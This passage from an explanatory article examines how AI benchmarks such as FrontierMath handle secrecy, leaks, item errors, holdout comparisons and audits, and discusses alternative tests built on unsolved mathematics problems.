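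The holdout set gives a more direct check. These scores for two later OpenAI models come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| Model | Problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
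| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI didn't have, so there is no sign of an unfair advantage, though those problems may be easier. On Tiers 1–3, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it is consistent with no advantage or a very large one. OpenAI also had the questions for the Tiers 1–3 holdout and could have asked its own mathematicians to solve them. It would be better to check whether other companies' models show the same difference between the two sets.

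### Should the items be public?

People who favour publishing a test's items argue that outsiders can't correct errors in items they can't see. FrontierMath is evidence for this argument. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A month later, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 more, 42% in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. By then, AI companies had been quoting scores on the test for about a year and a half.

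But publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will find errors quickly. SWE-bench Verified was public for about 18 months before OpenAI's audit led the company to abandon it. One of FrontierMath's few public problems contained a mistake that Epoch didn't correct until January 2026, almost 11 months after the set's date.

Those who favour secrecy argue that a leak does more lasting damage than an error. When Epoch found a fault in its grading of one Tier 4 problem, it regraded the models' old answers and corrected their scores, but nobody can withdraw a leaked problem from every company's training data. This is a good argument for keeping items private while they are in use, but it depends on the host looking for errors without outside pressure. Buyers may also have acted on the wrong scores before the correction. Even when a question is secret, its answer may already be public. GPT-5.4 Pro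 solved one Tier 4 problem after apparently finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work, and the problem's author hadn't known about the paper.

One compromise is to publish a sample. Skill-Mix released a tenth of its skills and topics, and FrontierMath released 12 problems. If a third of a test's items are badly flawed, a random sample of 12 will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If only 5% are flawed, the chance falls to 46%. A sample this small is therefore useful mainly for finding common faults. It also has to be random to be a fair guide, since makers who choose the examples are likely to choose good ones.

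Publishing retired items allows a complete audit, but only after people have used the scores. It also gives developers practice material for the next round. Wohnig and colleagues see this as an advantage, because researchers need open problems for everyday work and the secret exam can be kept for certification.

Auditors can check items sooner, while they are still in use. Wohnig and colleagues suggest an exam board with changing members from several institutions, which would also publish statistics on each test's topics and difficulty. But every added auditor could leak items, and someone has to choose and pay the auditors. AI makes the work cheaper, but an auditor who uses a closed commercial model sends the items, and probably the solutions, to the model's developer.

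Epoch has since tried tests that need much less secrecy. One consists of unsolved mathematics problems, with programs that check proposed solutions. Epoch charges for access to these programs but promises, on its *FrontierMath* page on open problems, to offer access on equal terms and never exclusively. Another test uses unsolved problems from a public list named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that 17 of the problems had been solved, all after the latest published training cut-off of any model it had tested, so there was no answer to leak when those models were trained. However, a problem is of little use for testing later models once someone publishes a solution. Few subjects outside mathematics and programming have a program that can recognise a correct answer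 nobody has seen before.
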